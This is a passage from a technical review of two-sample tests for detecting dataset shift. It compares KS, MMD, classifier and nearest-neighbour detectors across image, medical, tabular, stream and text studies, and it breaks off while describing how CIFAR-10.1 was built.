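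The simplest remedy is to fit the reduction on separate data. Rabanser and colleagues fitted theirs on training images, then compared held-out validation images with test images. A public encoder can be used without further fitting, provided neither sample was in its training data, and a random projection requires no fitting.

When there are no spare data, the tester can pool the two samples, remove the labels that show which sample each item came from, and fit the reduction to the pool. Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023), in *MMD-FUSE*, show that a permutation test stays valid after any fitting of this kind, including training an autoencoder. The fitted reduction is the same for every reshuffle, so it can't favour the real assignment, which is also why the median heuristic is safe. *Mixed Gaussian Projections for Two-Sample Testing of Functional Data* (2026) proves this for a version of PCA,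 provided the tester also chooses the number of components without the labels and keeps the components fixed during reshuffling. In the example with 1,000 features, PCA on the pool would stretch both samples equally, to a standard deviation of about 3.2.

Pooling also helps because, if two samples of equal size differ in their means by δ along some direction, the difference adds δ²/4 to the pooled variance in that direction. A large shift can therefore make its direction one of the leading components, even if PCA on the reference data would have left it out.

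A reduction that uses the labels needs stronger protection, usually by splitting the data, as with classifiers and deep kernels. This leaves fewer items for the test. Tian and colleagues combine splitting with pooling by training an autoencoder on all the items without labels. They then train a classifier or a kernel on top of it with the labels of one part, and run the permutation test on the other part. The representation therefore uses the held-out items but not their labels. On simulated data, MNIST and ImageNet, this method had more power than the leading earlier tests.

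The tester can also use the labels on all the data and repeat the fitting for every reshuffle, as in the slower permutation test for classifiers, but this takes a long time with neural networks. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2020) instead corrects the threshold mathematically to account for selecting the kernel on the same data. Biggs and colleagues report that the resulting test has low power in practice.

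## The Failing Loudly comparison of 2019 and its 2026 reproduction

Rabanser and colleagues ran KS tests, MMD and a classifier two-sample test on the same simulated shifts, using most of the reductions described in the previous section. Their best detector was a set of KS tests on an image classifier's softmax outputs, the probabilities it assigns to each class. They called this good news for practitioners, because anyone who already has a classifier can also use it to detect shift.

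### Ten shifts, two datasets and fourteen detectors

Rabanser and colleagues used MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained the image classifier and fitted the reductions on a fixed set of 50,000 MNIST or 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. From the remaining 20,000 images in each dataset, they drew a reference sample and a comparison sample, and altered only the comparison sample. They repeated each experiment with five random splits of the 20,000 images.

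Failing Loudly used six representations of the images: the raw pixels, the ten softmax outputs, and 32 features from each of PCA, a sparse random projection, a trained autoencoder and an untrained one. It ran KS tests with a Bonferroni correction on each representation and, separately, MMD with a permutation test. The other two detectors were a chi-squared test on the predicted class and a classifier two-sample test with one fixed network design. Every detector ran at the 5% level with 10 to 10,000 comparison images, except that MMD used at most 1,000 because of the computation it requires.

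The ten simulated shifts were:

- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100, presumably on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255
- image shifts of three strengths, which combined random rotation, translation and zoom
- adversarial changes, which are tiny changes to the pixels computed to make a classifier err
- class removal, which deleted images of one class (the 0s, in MNIST)
- class removal together with a medium image shift on half of the images
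- a comparison sample with images of only one class, some of them with a medium image shift

Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the items it could apply to. Ten shifts, three shares, two datasets and five splits gave 300 trials per detector at each sample size. The study also tested the detectors on some real pairs of datasets, such as MNIST and digits from the US postal service, and on the official splits of four collections, including the MNIST split that turned out not to be random. The averages below cover only the simulated shifts.

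| Representation | KS, 100 images | KS, 1,000 | KS, 10,000 | MMD, 100 | MMD, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% | 28% | 55% |
| Principal components | 36% | 54% | 63% | 38% | 55% |
| Sparse random projection | 27% | 55% | 68% | 31% | 54% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 33% | 56% | 77% | 43% | 61% |
| Trained autoencoder | 38% | 55% | 69% | 38% | 59% |
| Softmax outputs | 47% | 70% | 79% | 35% | 50% |

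The classifier two-sample test detected 21% of shifts with 100 images, 51% with 1,000 and 67% with 10,000. The chi-squared test on the predicted class detected about as many with 100 images (22%) but fewer with 1,000 (46%) and 10,000 (57%). Reducing ten probabilities to one predicted class therefore lost much of the evidence of shift.

A test at the 5% level that used no information from the data would reject in at most 5% of trials, so the baseline for chance is at most 5%, not the 50% that Rabanser and colleagues use. A detection rate of 21% is therefore poor but well above chance.

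### Results by type of shift

For the best KS detector and the best MMD detector, the study also gives a separate rate for each shift.

| Shift | KS on softmax outputs, 100 images | 1,000 | 10,000 | MMD on untrained autoencoder, 100 images | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 3% | 10% | 10% | 3% | 7% |
| Medium noise | 13% | 23% | 37% | 3% | 30% |
| Large noise | 63% | 87% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
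| Small image shift | 30% | 70% | 93% | 30% | 63% |
| Medium image shift | 67% | 90% | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| Large image shift | 70% | 97% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| Adversarial changes | 43% | 83% | 90% | 27% | 40% |
| Class removal | 7% | 40% | 70% | 13% | 30% |
| Class removal and medium image shift | 93% | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| One class only and medium image shift | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

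With 10,000 images, KS on the softmax outputs missed about 60 of its 300 shifts, and 46 of those were small or medium noise. The study's text lists medium noise among both the easily detectable shifts and the hard ones. It belongs with the hard ones, because the table shows a detection rate of only 37% with 10,000 images.

Detection rates for class removal are low because removing only part of a class can change the classifier's outputs too little for the test to detect. Removing a tenth of the 0s lowers their share of the images from 10% to 9.1%. If the classifier is nearly always right and confident, the gap between the two cumulative curves for that class's probability is then about 0.009. With ten outputs and 10,000 images in each sample, the test needs a gap of about 0.024 after the Bonferroni correction. Removing half of the 0s produces a gap of 0.047, and removing all of them produces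 0.10. The test should therefore detect two of the three levels of removal, or 67%, and the observed rate was 70%. With 1,000 images, only complete removal produces a large enough gap, so the expected rate is 33%, and the observed rate was 40%.

The share of affected items mattered about as much as the type of shift. With 1,000 images, KS on softmax outputs detected 54% of shifts that affected a tenth of the items, 72% of those that affected half and 84% of those that affected all. For MMD on the untrained autoencoder, the rates were 44%, 60% and 78%. The 10% figures overstate how well the tests detect small shares, because part of each combined shift stayed the same whatever the share. In the "one class only" shift, for example, all the comparison images come from one class even when the image shift affects only a tenth of them. KS on softmax outputs detected every combined shift at this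 sample size, and excluding them lowers its rate for a 10% share from 54% to about 43%.

### How the choice of shifts affects the ranking

The 70% for KS on softmax outputs is an unweighted average over the ten shifts in the table. Five of them involve rotating, moving or zooming images, three are noise, and only one is a pure change in the class mix. There is no evidence that shifts occur in these proportions in practice, and other proportions can change the ranking.

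On the three noise shifts alone, MMD on the untrained autoencoder leads 46% to 40% at 1,000 images. The adversarial changes favor the softmax detector, because they disturb a classifier's outputs while barely altering the pixels. Leaving them out cuts the softmax detector's lead from nine points to five. A tester who expects a particular kind of shift should therefore use the rates for that kind instead of the average.

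Pooling MNIST with CIFAR-10 has a similar effect, since a combined detection rate of 50% could mean 50% on each dataset or 100% on one and 0% on the other. In the 2026 reproduction, detection rates for some shifts were about 40 points higher on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

### What five splits can show

With five splits, the detection rate for one combination of shift, share and dataset can take only six values, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. Five detections out of five are compatible with a true power as low as 48%, by the usual 95% confidence interval. Each rate in the table of shifts comes from 30 trials, so its standard error is about 9 points when the true rate is near 50%. The difference between 63% and 70% on small image shifts could therefore easily be due to chance.

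The averages over 300 trials have a standard error of about 3 points if the trials are independent. They are not quite independent, because the five splits reuse the same 20,000 images and the same trained networks. At the largest sample size, a new split only divides the same images into two different halves. In the KS column at 1,000 images, the rates for the four reductions to 32 features run from 54% to 56%, which is too close to rank them. The 14-point lead of the softmax outputs over the next best KS detector is much too large to be due to chance in the splits, although it still depends on the choice of shifts.

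Five splits are also too few to check the false alarm rate. A faulty test that raises false alarms on 20% of unshifted splits would still raise none in five such splits about a third of the time.

### The 2026 reproduction

Pullu and colleagues reran part of the benchmark in 2026 to check their own software before applying it to data streams and a large e-commerce table. They reimplemented three detectors: KS on raw pixels, KS on 32 sparse random projections, and MMD with a Gaussian kernel. They used the same ten shifts, three shares and five splits.

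For each detector, the 2026 reproduction averaged the absolute difference between its detection rate and the published rate across sample sizes. These averages ranged from 3.0 to 5.3 percentage points. Two independent runs of 300 trials with the same true power near 50% would differ by about 3 points on average, so most of the discrepancy could be chance. The reproduced rates for MMD at 1,000 images and raw-pixel KS at 10,000 were within 0.7 points of the published ones.

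The two largest deviations were both for KS on random projections. The detection rate fell from the published 15% to about 1% at 10 images, and from 55% to about 41% at 1,000 images. Pullu and colleagues link the first drop to the coarse steps of the KS statistic in tiny samples, and they have no full explanation for the second. The size of the reference sample might explain both. Rabanser and colleagues describe varying the number of comparison images. If they kept all 10,000 reference images throughout, the test would need a gap of just under 0.6 on one of the 32 features to detect a shift with ten comparison images. With ten images on each side, it would need a gap of 0.9. But then raw-pixel KS should also have done worse in the reproduction at small sample sizes, and its deviations there were smaller.

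The reproduction adds a breakdown by dataset that the original averages lack. These are the rates with 1,000 images.

| Shift | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined image and class shifts | 100% for all three detectors | about 60% for all three |
| Class removal | MMD 60%, KS at most 27% | MMD 27%, KS at most 13% |
| Adversarial changes | not broken out in the text | MMD 7%, KS 0% |

The adversarial and class-removal rates come from only 15 trials each, so the 7% is one detection in 15. Even so, the gap between the datasets is wide, and detection rates on colour photographs are likely to be lower than the pooled averages. The adversarial row also supports the suspicion about the choice of shifts, because pixel-based detectors found almost nothing on CIFAR-10, while KS on softmax outputs caught 83% of adversarial shifts across both datasets in the original study.

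Raw-pixel KS detected noise with fewer images than MMD. Its median p-value fell below 0.05 from 50 images when noise affected every image, from 200 when it affected half, and only at 10,000 when it affected a tenth. MMD's fell below 0.05 only when noise affected every image, and that took 1,000 images. A simple calculation for MNIST reproduces the KS pattern. Pixels near the edge of a digit image are almost always black. Noise pushes about half of their values up and half down, so the gap between the cumulative curves is about half the share of affected images: 0.5, 0.25 or 0.05. With a Bonferroni correction for 784 pixels, detection requires a gap of about 0.46 with 50 images a side, 0.23 with 200 and 0.03 with 10,000. Testing pixels one at a time therefore works well for noise on a uniform background, but the advantage would shrink on photographs, which have few constant pixels.

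#### Control runs without a shift

Pullu and colleagues also tested two further detectors on 60 comparisons with no shift, 30 per dataset. One was MMD with 500 random Fourier features. Its false alarm rate was compatible with 5% at every sample size, though with only 60 runs, even six false alarms (10%) would have been compatible with 5%. It had similar power to exact MMD and could handle 10,000 images.

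The other detector, sliced Wasserstein distance, projects the data onto random directions and averages the distance between the two samples along them. Pullu and colleagues flagged a shift whenever this distance exceeded a fixed threshold of 0.05, without a permutation test, and the detector raised false alarms in 50% to 100% of the unshifted comparisons. Its detection rates on shifted images therefore don't measure its power.

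### Has anyone reproduced the softmax result?

The reproduction left out the softmax outputs, so it did not test the best-known result of Failing Loudly. Its success with three other detectors makes a major error in the benchmark less likely, but it can't confirm a figure that depends on a separately trained classifier. No published study appears to have rerun KS on softmax outputs on the original benchmark.

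In 2022, Kübler and colleagues ran new tests on the same shifts, but they copied the softmax figures from the original tables for comparison instead of reproducing them. One of their new tests applied AutoTST, rather than KS tests, to softmax outputs. It detected 47% of shifts with 100 images, 65% with 1,000 and 72% with 10,000, compared with 47%, 70% and 79% in the original. Some loss is to be expected, since AutoTST uses half of its data for training.

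Their results also confirm the weakness of softmax outputs as a representation. With 10,000 images, AutoTST on softmax outputs detected 3% of small noise and 13% of medium noise, while the same method on raw pixels detected 80% and 83%. The noise was detectable in the images, but the classifier had filtered it out. Independent evidence therefore supports the softmax outputs' insensitivity to noise better than it supports their headline detection rate.

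The closest thing to a replication on other data is the ImageNet study by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, who used three networks and 15 random splits. Among the earlier methods they tried, KS on softmax outputs performed best overall, as in the original study. They report ranking scores instead of detection rates at the 5% level, so their results can't be compared directly with the original ones.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues also proposed a detector that did better with small batches. It sets ten confidence thresholds, each exceeded by a known share of the reference images, and checks whether too few images in a new batch exceed them. With 50 images, it ranked batches correctly 94% to 95% of the time, depending on the network, against 82% to 89% for KS on softmax outputs. The detectors listed as best in Failing Loudly are the best of fourteen, all based on two-sample tests. The main criticism in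 the paper's NeurIPS (2019) meta-review was the lack of comparison with other approaches, and the new detector's results provide one.

### The three conclusions against the tables

Rabanser and colleagues drew three main conclusions. The first is that testing a classifier's softmax outputs works well across a wide variety of shifts, even when the assumptions behind black-box shift detection fail. The tables support this on average. KS on softmax outputs had the highest detection rate at every sample size from 20 images up, and at 10 images it was one point behind MMD on the untrained autoencoder. But it did not work well on small or medium noise.

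The part about assumptions is harder to judge because the shifts differ in size as well as in kind, so the tables can't isolate the effect of a broken assumption. Pure class removal is the only one of the ten shifts that meets the conditions of Lipton and colleagues' proof, yet the softmax detector did worse on it than on most of the shifts that break them. This is probably because the removals were small, as the arithmetic above shows.

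The softmax detector also had an advantage over the classifier two-sample test, because its classifier had already been trained on 40,000 or 50,000 labelled images. Better tests have since closed most of the gap. Kübler and colleagues' AutoTST on raw pixels was within three points of KS on softmax outputs at every size from 100 to 1,000 images. At 10,000 images it was ahead, 87% to 79%. MMDAgg, which combines several kernels, reached 79% at 10,000 images, a size at which the original study ran no kernel test. The case for softmax outputs is therefore strongest with 50 images or fewer, where they led AutoTST on raw pixels by up to ten points.

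The second conclusion is that separate tests on each feature perform about as well as one multivariate test. In the first version of the paper, from 2018, Rabanser and colleagues reported that the separate tests did better in most cases. The final wording fits the tables more closely, since KS averages 57% and MMD 56% over the six representations at 1,000 images. But the better test depended on the representation, with MMD 4 to 5 points ahead on the two autoencoders and KS 20 points ahead on the softmax outputs.

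The softmax outputs may explain that lead, because confident classifiers give probabilities very close to 0 or 1. If a shift lowers a typical top probability from 0.9999 to 0.999, the order of the values changes a lot and a KS test can detect it, but the distances between items hardly change, so a Gaussian kernel with an ordinary bandwidth can't. The near-tie is also weak evidence about other kinds of shift. KS tests fail completely when only the relations between features change, as in the height-and-weight example, and none of the ten shifts was designed to do that. "Comparable" fairly describes the tests' performance on these image shifts, but not necessarily on tabular data or changes in correlation.

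The tables give the least support to the third conclusion, that a classifier trained to separate the samples helps to identify the type of shift and whether it is harmful. They contain no score for how often anyone identified the type correctly. The evidence consists of examples, such as the slanted 6s in MNIST, and a heuristic for judging harm from the labels of the most suspicious images. The examples illustrate the conclusion well, and inspecting suspicious images is useful whichever test flagged a shift.

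The same classifier did badly as a detector, finding 1% of shifts with 10 images and 11% with 50. Rabanser and colleagues write that its performance catches up with the other detectors' as the samples grow, but with 10,000 images it still ranked sixth of the eight detectors that ran at that size, 12 percentage points behind KS on softmax outputs and 5 behind KS on raw pixels. The fixed network design explains much of this, since Kübler and colleagues' automated model selection raised the detection rate at 10,000 images from 67% to 86%, even with rounded scores. Because the original result comes from one particular classifier, it is weak evidence against classifier tests in general.

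## Comparisons on medical images, tables, text and production data

In the Failing Loudly comparison, KS tests on a classifier's outputs had the most power and a classifier trained to separate the samples was among the weakest detectors. On medical images, Koch and colleagues found nearly the reverse. They compared three tests, each of which relies on a neural network:

- a classifier test, which trains a network to separate the samples and compares its average logits on held-out images
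- an MMD test with a learned kernel, also run on held-out images
- KS tests with a Bonferroni correction on the outputs of the task classifier that a hospital already uses

The classifier and MMD tests train on unlabelled images from both samples, and the KS tests only on labelled reference images.

### Subgroup shift in medical images

Koch and colleagues first tested MNIST digits, drawing random rectangles over half of the reference digits and all of the comparison digits. A digit classifier was right on 98.6% of the intact digits and 91.9% of the covered ones, so missing this shift would do harm. The classifier test and the MMD test both detected it reliably with 100 or more images per sample, and the classifier test was clearly better. The KS tests had little power even with 500 images per sample.

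For the Camelyon17 tissue patches, the comparison sample came from a single hospital. The classifier test detected this shift very reliably, and MMD did well with about 50 or more patches. The KS tests had less power, and their power varied a lot between hospitals.

The largest experiment used 130,576 retinal photographs from diabetes screening. The task classifier graded diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) on a five-step scale. The reference sample came from the whole collection and the comparison sample from one subgroup. The table gives the power with 100 images per sample.

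| Comparison sample | Classifier, 512-pixel images | Classifier, 96-pixel images | Learned-kernel MMD, 96-pixel images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest accepted image quality only | 100% | 99% | 22% |
| Patients with other eye diseases | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| One ethnic group (average over groups) | 99% | 98% | 80% |
| Women only | 78% | 8% | 6% |

MMD ran only on the small images because comparing every pair at full resolution took too much computation. For patient sex, the classifier test scored only 8% on the small images, so the gap between its 78% at full resolution and MMD's 6% comes mostly from resolution. With 500 small images per sample, though, the classifier test scored 66% and MMD 18%. Resolution hardly mattered for image quality, so the gap there between the classifier test's 100% and MMD's 22% comes from the tests themselves.

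The KS tests on the grading outputs detected the quality shift in 24% of draws and failed completely on patient sex, much as Roschewitz and colleagues found with chest X-rays. They did notably well on patients with other eye diseases, probably because those diseases change the classifier's grades.

Some of these shifts are also smaller than others by construction. If a subgroup makes up a share s of the reference distribution, the total variation distance between the subgroup and the whole is at most 1 − s. Women are the subjects of 60% of the retinal photographs, so with equal samples from the subgroup and the whole, even a classifier that recognised sex perfectly could tell which sample a held-out image came from only 70% of the time. Patients with other eye diseases make up a tenth of the collection, so the maximum accuracy for that subgroup is 95%.

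### The training data behind the power figures

Koch and colleagues retrained all three tests for the image-quality shift on smaller parts of the training data, again using 100 images per sample when running each test.

| Share of the training data | Classifier | Learned-kernel MMD | KS on task outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 22% | 24% |
| 10% | 95% | 24% | 25% |
| 1% | 72% | 14% | 3% |

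The classifier test keeps most of its power with very little training data. MMD has about the same power with a tenth of the training data as with all of it, so a shortage of training images can't explain its low power. With 1% of the data, the KS tests on the task classifier's outputs detect shift no more often than they raise false alarms, apparently because the classifier is so poor.

The image count in power "with 100 images" excludes the images used to train a test. In the full experiment, the classifier had up to 31,621 low-quality photographs to train on. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) reran the comparison on nearly the same collection with limited training data. With 500 training images and 500 test images from each distribution, the classifier test always detected the shifts in image quality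 and eye disease. With 1,000 training images and 100 test images, it detected the quality shift in 81% of draws, compared with 15% for MMD.

Detecting a shift in patient sex took far more images. The classifier test reached 79% only with 30,000 training images and 500 test images from each distribution. With 1,000 training images, it did no better than chance.

This way of counting puts the KS tests at a disadvantage, because they could use every comparison image for testing. With five class probabilities and 100 images a side, they detect a shift only if one of the gaps reaches 0.23, but a gap of 0.07 is enough with 1,100 images a side, the total the classifier test used. Neither study compared the tests with equal total data, so some of the classifier's lead over the KS tests may come from the extra images.

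The later study also shows that a shift is much easier to detect when the comparison sample contains items of a kind that the reference sample lacks. When the comparison sample contained only photographs too poor to grade, all three tests detected the shift every time with 100 training images and at most about 200 test images. A shift to Latin American patients, who make up about 70% of the collection, was much harder to detect. The classifier test detected it nearly every time with 2,000 training images, and the other two tests did not detect it.

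Koch and colleagues propose using these tests for the monitoring that European law requires of medical-device makers once a product is on sale. A detected shift would lead to an investigation rather than an automatic correction, because many shifts are harmless.

### Twenty-one tabular datasets

Most deployed models use tables rather than images. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, compared detectors on 21 classification datasets with 5 to 370 features. They simulated ten types of shift, including four kinds of selection bias, in which some rows are more likely than others to enter the comparison sample. They ran KS tests on raw features, principal components, random projections and a task model's outputs. They also ran a chi-squared test on the task model's predicted classes and a classifier two-sample test. The task model and the classifier were both random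 forests, which average the votes of many decision trees. They left out MMD because Rabanser and colleagues had found it about as good as separate tests.

The table shows detection rates with 1,000 rows per sample for six of the ten shifts. The last column is for an ensemble that combines KS tests on the raw features with KS tests on the outputs.

| Shift | KS on task outputs | KS on raw features | Classifier | Ensemble |
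|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the largest class removed | 23% | 11% | 0% | 34% |
| Only one class left | 60% | 55% | 46% | 73% |
| Small Gaussian noise | 74% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Adversarial noise (boundary attack) | 72% | 77% | 70% | 98% |
| Rows near the overall average favoured | 4% | 20% | 10% | 34% |
| Rows near the smallest class favoured | 44% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Overall, KS tests on raw features made the correct decision 69% of the time, the classifier 66%, and KS tests on the outputs 54%. These overall figures also count one comparison without a shift per dataset, so a detector that never reported a shift would score 9%. KS tests on the outputs did best only when the class mix changed. On photographs, a network's outputs summarise thousands of pixels that mean little individually, but the columns of a table usually mean something by themselves, so compressing them into class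 probabilities helps less and can hide more of a shift.

The detection rates understate the power of a single test, because Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt averaged the p-values from five runs and counted a detection only if the average was below the significance level. If four runs give a p-value near zero and the fifth gives 0.3, the average is 0.06 and the shift counts as missed at the 5% level. With no shift, five independent p-values would average below 0.05 less than once in 100,000 times. The order of the detectors is therefore more informative than the rates, which are not directly comparable with those of Koch and colleagues.

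#### Tuned significance levels

For the ensembles, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt replaced the Bonferroni significance level with one tuned to each dataset. They split the reference data in half at random 100 times, ran the detector on each pair of halves, and set the level at the p-value that only 5% of these unshifted comparisons fell below.

For a task with two classes, the Bonferroni level is 0.025, but the tuned level averaged 0.089. The two class probabilities add up to 1, so the two KS tests always give the same result and the correction halves the level unnecessarily. This explains an increase from 0.025 to 0.05. Ties may explain some of the remaining increase, because they make KS p-values too large, and a random forest with 100 trees often gives probabilities in steps of 0.01. Three of the datasets also had a class with fewer than 1% of the rows, which pushed the p-values strongly towards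 1.

The tuned ensemble was right in 75% of cases with 1,000 rows, compared with 69% for the best single detector. With 100 rows the figures were 54% and 45%, and with 2,000 rows they were 83% and 75%. These gains come from both combining detectors and tuning their significance levels, since the single detectors used the standard levels. In separate rankings by the number of rows needed, tuning helped both single detectors and ensembles on nearly every shift. Averaging the p-values probably exaggerates the benefit of tuning, because one poor run can then prevent a detection, which makes a looser level more helpful.

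Detection also depends on the task model's accuracy. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt replaced a growing share of the model's predictions with random ones and repeated the KS tests on its outputs. At 87% accuracy, the tests detected 82% of small-noise shifts. They still detected 70% at 63% accuracy, but 42% at 52% accuracy and only 5% at 44%.

### Streams in which only the labelling rule changes

None of these comparisons included concept shift. Pullu and colleagues tested for it on 20 simulated data streams from five families. In each stream, the rule that assigns the labels changes three times while the distribution of the inputs stays the same. Because the shift can't be detected from the inputs alone, Pullu and colleagues added the label to each item as an extra column. They then compared the first half of each stream with the second.

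Exact MMD, MMD with random Fourier features and KS tests on random projections detected the change in all five families. KS tests on single columns missed the change in every stream of two families, SINE and MIXED. This can happen, for example, if a feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label is "yes" above one half before the change and "yes" below one half after it. Half of the labels are "yes" in both periods, so neither column's distribution changes, but each feature value now has the opposite label.

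The sliced Wasserstein distance also flagged all five families. This is weak evidence because the same threshold produced false alarms in at least half of the unshifted image comparisons.

Pullu and colleagues say they can't fully tell whether the joint tests succeeded by detecting the changed relation between inputs and labels or a change in the share of each label. In the Random Tree family, the stream generator rescaled the label column at each change, so even tests on a single column detected the change. The researchers suggest repeating the tests on the inputs alone, on the labels alone and with the labels shuffled.

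They also slid a pair of windows of 5,000 items each along the streams to find out when the rule changed. In three of the four families they plotted, the p-value of exact MMD fell below 0.05 around every change and stayed high between changes. KS tests on single columns again found no change in SINE or MIXED. KS tests on random projections succeeded only partially, in two families, because the signal was weak at some changes.

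### A table of 137.5 million rows

In the third part of their work, Pullu and colleagues used a table from the live recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online marketplace. The table contains no outcomes, so they constructed a label. At first, a row is positive if a collection of products has any visual similarity to the item it was built around, which holds for 22% of rows. After the change, some rows are instead labelled by a rule based on text similarity, which holds for 45%.

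They cut the table into 50 blocks of about 2.75 million rows and began the change 60% of the way through. Each test compared every block with a fixed reference sample, using ten original columns and the constructed label. In a fully affected block, the change flipped about 26% of the labels in the strong setting and 1.4% in the weak one. The change was sudden, gradual (in two forms) or on-and-off.

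| Test | Setting | Affected blocks detected | False alarms in unaffected blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS on single columns | Both | 100% | 100% |
| KS on random projections | Both | 100% | 100% |
| Exact MMD on 3,000 rows | Both | 100% | 98.4% |
| MMD with random features | Strong | 80.4% | 3.2% |
| MMD with random features | Weak | 0% | 3.2% |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | Strong | 82.7% | about 10% |
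| Sliced Wasserstein distance | Weak | about 14% | about 10% |

KS tests on single columns raised an alarm on every block because the identifier columns always differed from the reference sample. Pullu and colleagues suspect that exact MMD failed because they re-estimated its bandwidth for each block. A simpler possibility is that its permutation test also detected the persistent differences between the reference sample and the blocks.

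Pullu and colleagues ran MMD with random features without a permutation test. They set its threshold from the 29 blocks before the change in one scenario, so it reported a shift only when a block differed from the reference sample by more than usual. Such a threshold would probably not have helped the other three tests, because their statistics hardly rose with the size of the change. Averaged over both settings, the correlation between the statistic and the size of the change was between −0.09 and 0.11 for those tests, compared with 0.43 for MMD with random features.

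The 3.2% corresponds to one unaffected block in each scenario. This is almost certainly block 25, where Pullu and colleagues found a real difference in the data. Its product collections were 19% larger than average, and all its similarity scores were lower. If so, the test raised no false alarms in the strict sense. However, they set the threshold partly from the same blocks they used to measure the false alarm rate, and they ran each scenario only once. The detection rate is also uncertain. The test detected the sudden change in 20 of 21 blocks and each gradual change in 15 of 21, and the 95% interval for 15 of 21 is 50% to 86%.

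The strong result was also easier to achieve than it looks. The text rule raises the share of positive labels from 22% to about 32% in a fully affected block, so comparing that column alone would have detected the change.

In the weak setting, the share of positive labels rises by only about 0.6 percentage points. With 100,000 reference rows, the standard error of the difference is about 0.13 points, so the data may well be enough to detect this rise, provided that the share doesn't naturally vary by as much between blocks. The threshold was part of the problem, because the spike at block 25 had raised it to 15 times the average value before the change. Pullu and colleagues describe the failure as specific to this set-up and leave open where between the two settings detection becomes possible.

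### Text from people and from a language model

*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) compares five tests on sentence embeddings of scientific abstracts, some written by people and some by the language model GPT-4. The tests are MMD with a Gaussian kernel, Hotelling's test for means, the Sinkhorn divergence (a measure of how far one sample must move to match the other) and two nearest-neighbour tests. The comparison does not include a classifier test or a KS test.

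Their own test, ASK-NN, counts how many reference items have another reference item as their nearest neighbour in the pooled data. With 100 items in each sample and no shift, the expected count is 100 × 99/199, or about 50. A much higher count suggests that the comparison items come from a different distribution.

Most of the tests separated human-written from machine-written abstracts at moderate sample sizes. The false alarm rate was a bigger problem for ASK-NN than its power. Its standard threshold comes from a large-sample formula, and on the text embeddings the false alarm rate could stray from the intended 5%. When Zakharov and colleagues calculated the p-value by shuffling the labels instead, the rate returned to about 5% and the test kept its power.

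On simulated normal data with 250 items per sample and up to 2,500 features, the ranking of the tests by power depended on the type of shift. MMD and Hotelling's test had the most power when the means differed. When the comparison sample had a larger variance, ASK-NN had the most power, followed by MMD, and an older nearest-neighbour test, which counts matches in both samples, lost almost all its power.

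The distances between items explain that failure. Suppose there are 1,000 features, each with a standard deviation of 1 in the reference sample and 1.5 in the comparison sample. The typical squared distance is 2,000 between two reference items, 3,250 between a reference item and a comparison item, and 4,500 between two comparison items. Nearly every item's nearest neighbour is then a reference item, so nearly all the reference items match their neighbour's sample and almost none of the comparison items do. The total number of matches is about the same as expected by chance. ASK-NN counts matches only for the reference items, so it detects the shift easily. By the same reasoning, it should miss a comparison sample with a much smaller variance, because the count would fall and the test rejects only when the count is high. Zakharov and colleagues simulated only larger variances.

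They also used the tests to flag language-model answers that the source text does not support, by comparing the model's internal representations of each prompt and response. On a set of conversational questions, MMD scored highest of the five tests with one model (0.73, where guessing scores 0.5) and lowest with another (0.68, against 0.78 for ASK-NN). The margins of error are wide (0.03 to 0.07), but the questions and tests were the same for both models, so the change in order comes from the models' answers and representations.

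### Why the rankings conflict

Each study varied some conditions while holding others fixed, and these internal comparisons explain most of the disagreement between studies.

| Condition | Effect within one study | Conflict it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and network | For Koch and colleagues' classifier test, power on image quality fell from 100% to 72% with 1% of the training data, and to 49% with a small network | The classifier test did badly in Failing Loudly, where a fixed network trained on half of each sample, and came first on retinal photographs, where it had thousands of training images |
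| Representation | Power on patient sex fell from 78% to 8% when Koch and colleagues shrank the images | KS tests on task outputs led in Failing Loudly but missed patient sex, which the grading outputs barely reflect |
| Type of shift | In Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt's tables, KS on outputs beat KS on raw features by 23% to 11% when part of a class was missing, and lost by 44% to 100% when rows near the smallest class were favoured | Task outputs came first on images and trailed on tables, where four of the ten shifts were selection bias |
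| Calibration | Shuffling the labels brought ASK-NN's false alarm rate back to about 5% | MMD with random features did far better than exact MMD on the Trendyol table, although the two had similar power on images |

Liu and colleagues found that learned kernels had more power than classifier tests, but Koch and colleagues found the opposite. This conflict does not fit well in any of these rows. Koch and colleagues suspect that training explains the difference, because researchers know how to train image classifiers well but have much less experience with maximising MMD. They also trained their kernel to maximise only the MMD estimate, leaving out the variance term in Liu and colleagues' target because including it had not helped in their earlier work. Their result is therefore strong evidence for classifier tests on medical images, but weaker evidence against learned kernels in general.

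## Detecting a near-copy of a benchmark

In the comparisons so far, researchers mostly created the shifts by altering images, picking subgroups or changing labels. It is harder to detect a difference between a test set and a second set built to match it, so a statistical test would be most likely to miss a swap between two such evaluation sets. The standard example is CIFAR-10.1, a replica of the CIFAR-10 test set.

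### Building CIFAR-10.1

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, wanted to know whether years of tuning models on one test set had inflated the published accuracies. To find out, they needed new images from CIFAR-10's source, Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures gathered by entering about 75,000 nouns into search engines. Every CIFAR-10 image has an exact copy there, so they could look up the keyword behind each one. The keywords matter because they can be odd, such as "stealth bomber", the most common one in the airplane class.

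They then built the new set in five steps:

1. They listed the 25 most common keywords in each of the ten classes. Together these cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10.
2. One author took the role of the original student annotators, looked through the CIFAR-10 images for each keyword and selected new ones from Tiny Images, about 9,000 in all.
3. A second author removed images that were unclear or broke the original labelling instructions.
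4. They sampled from the remaining images so that each keyword had the same share as in CIFAR-10.
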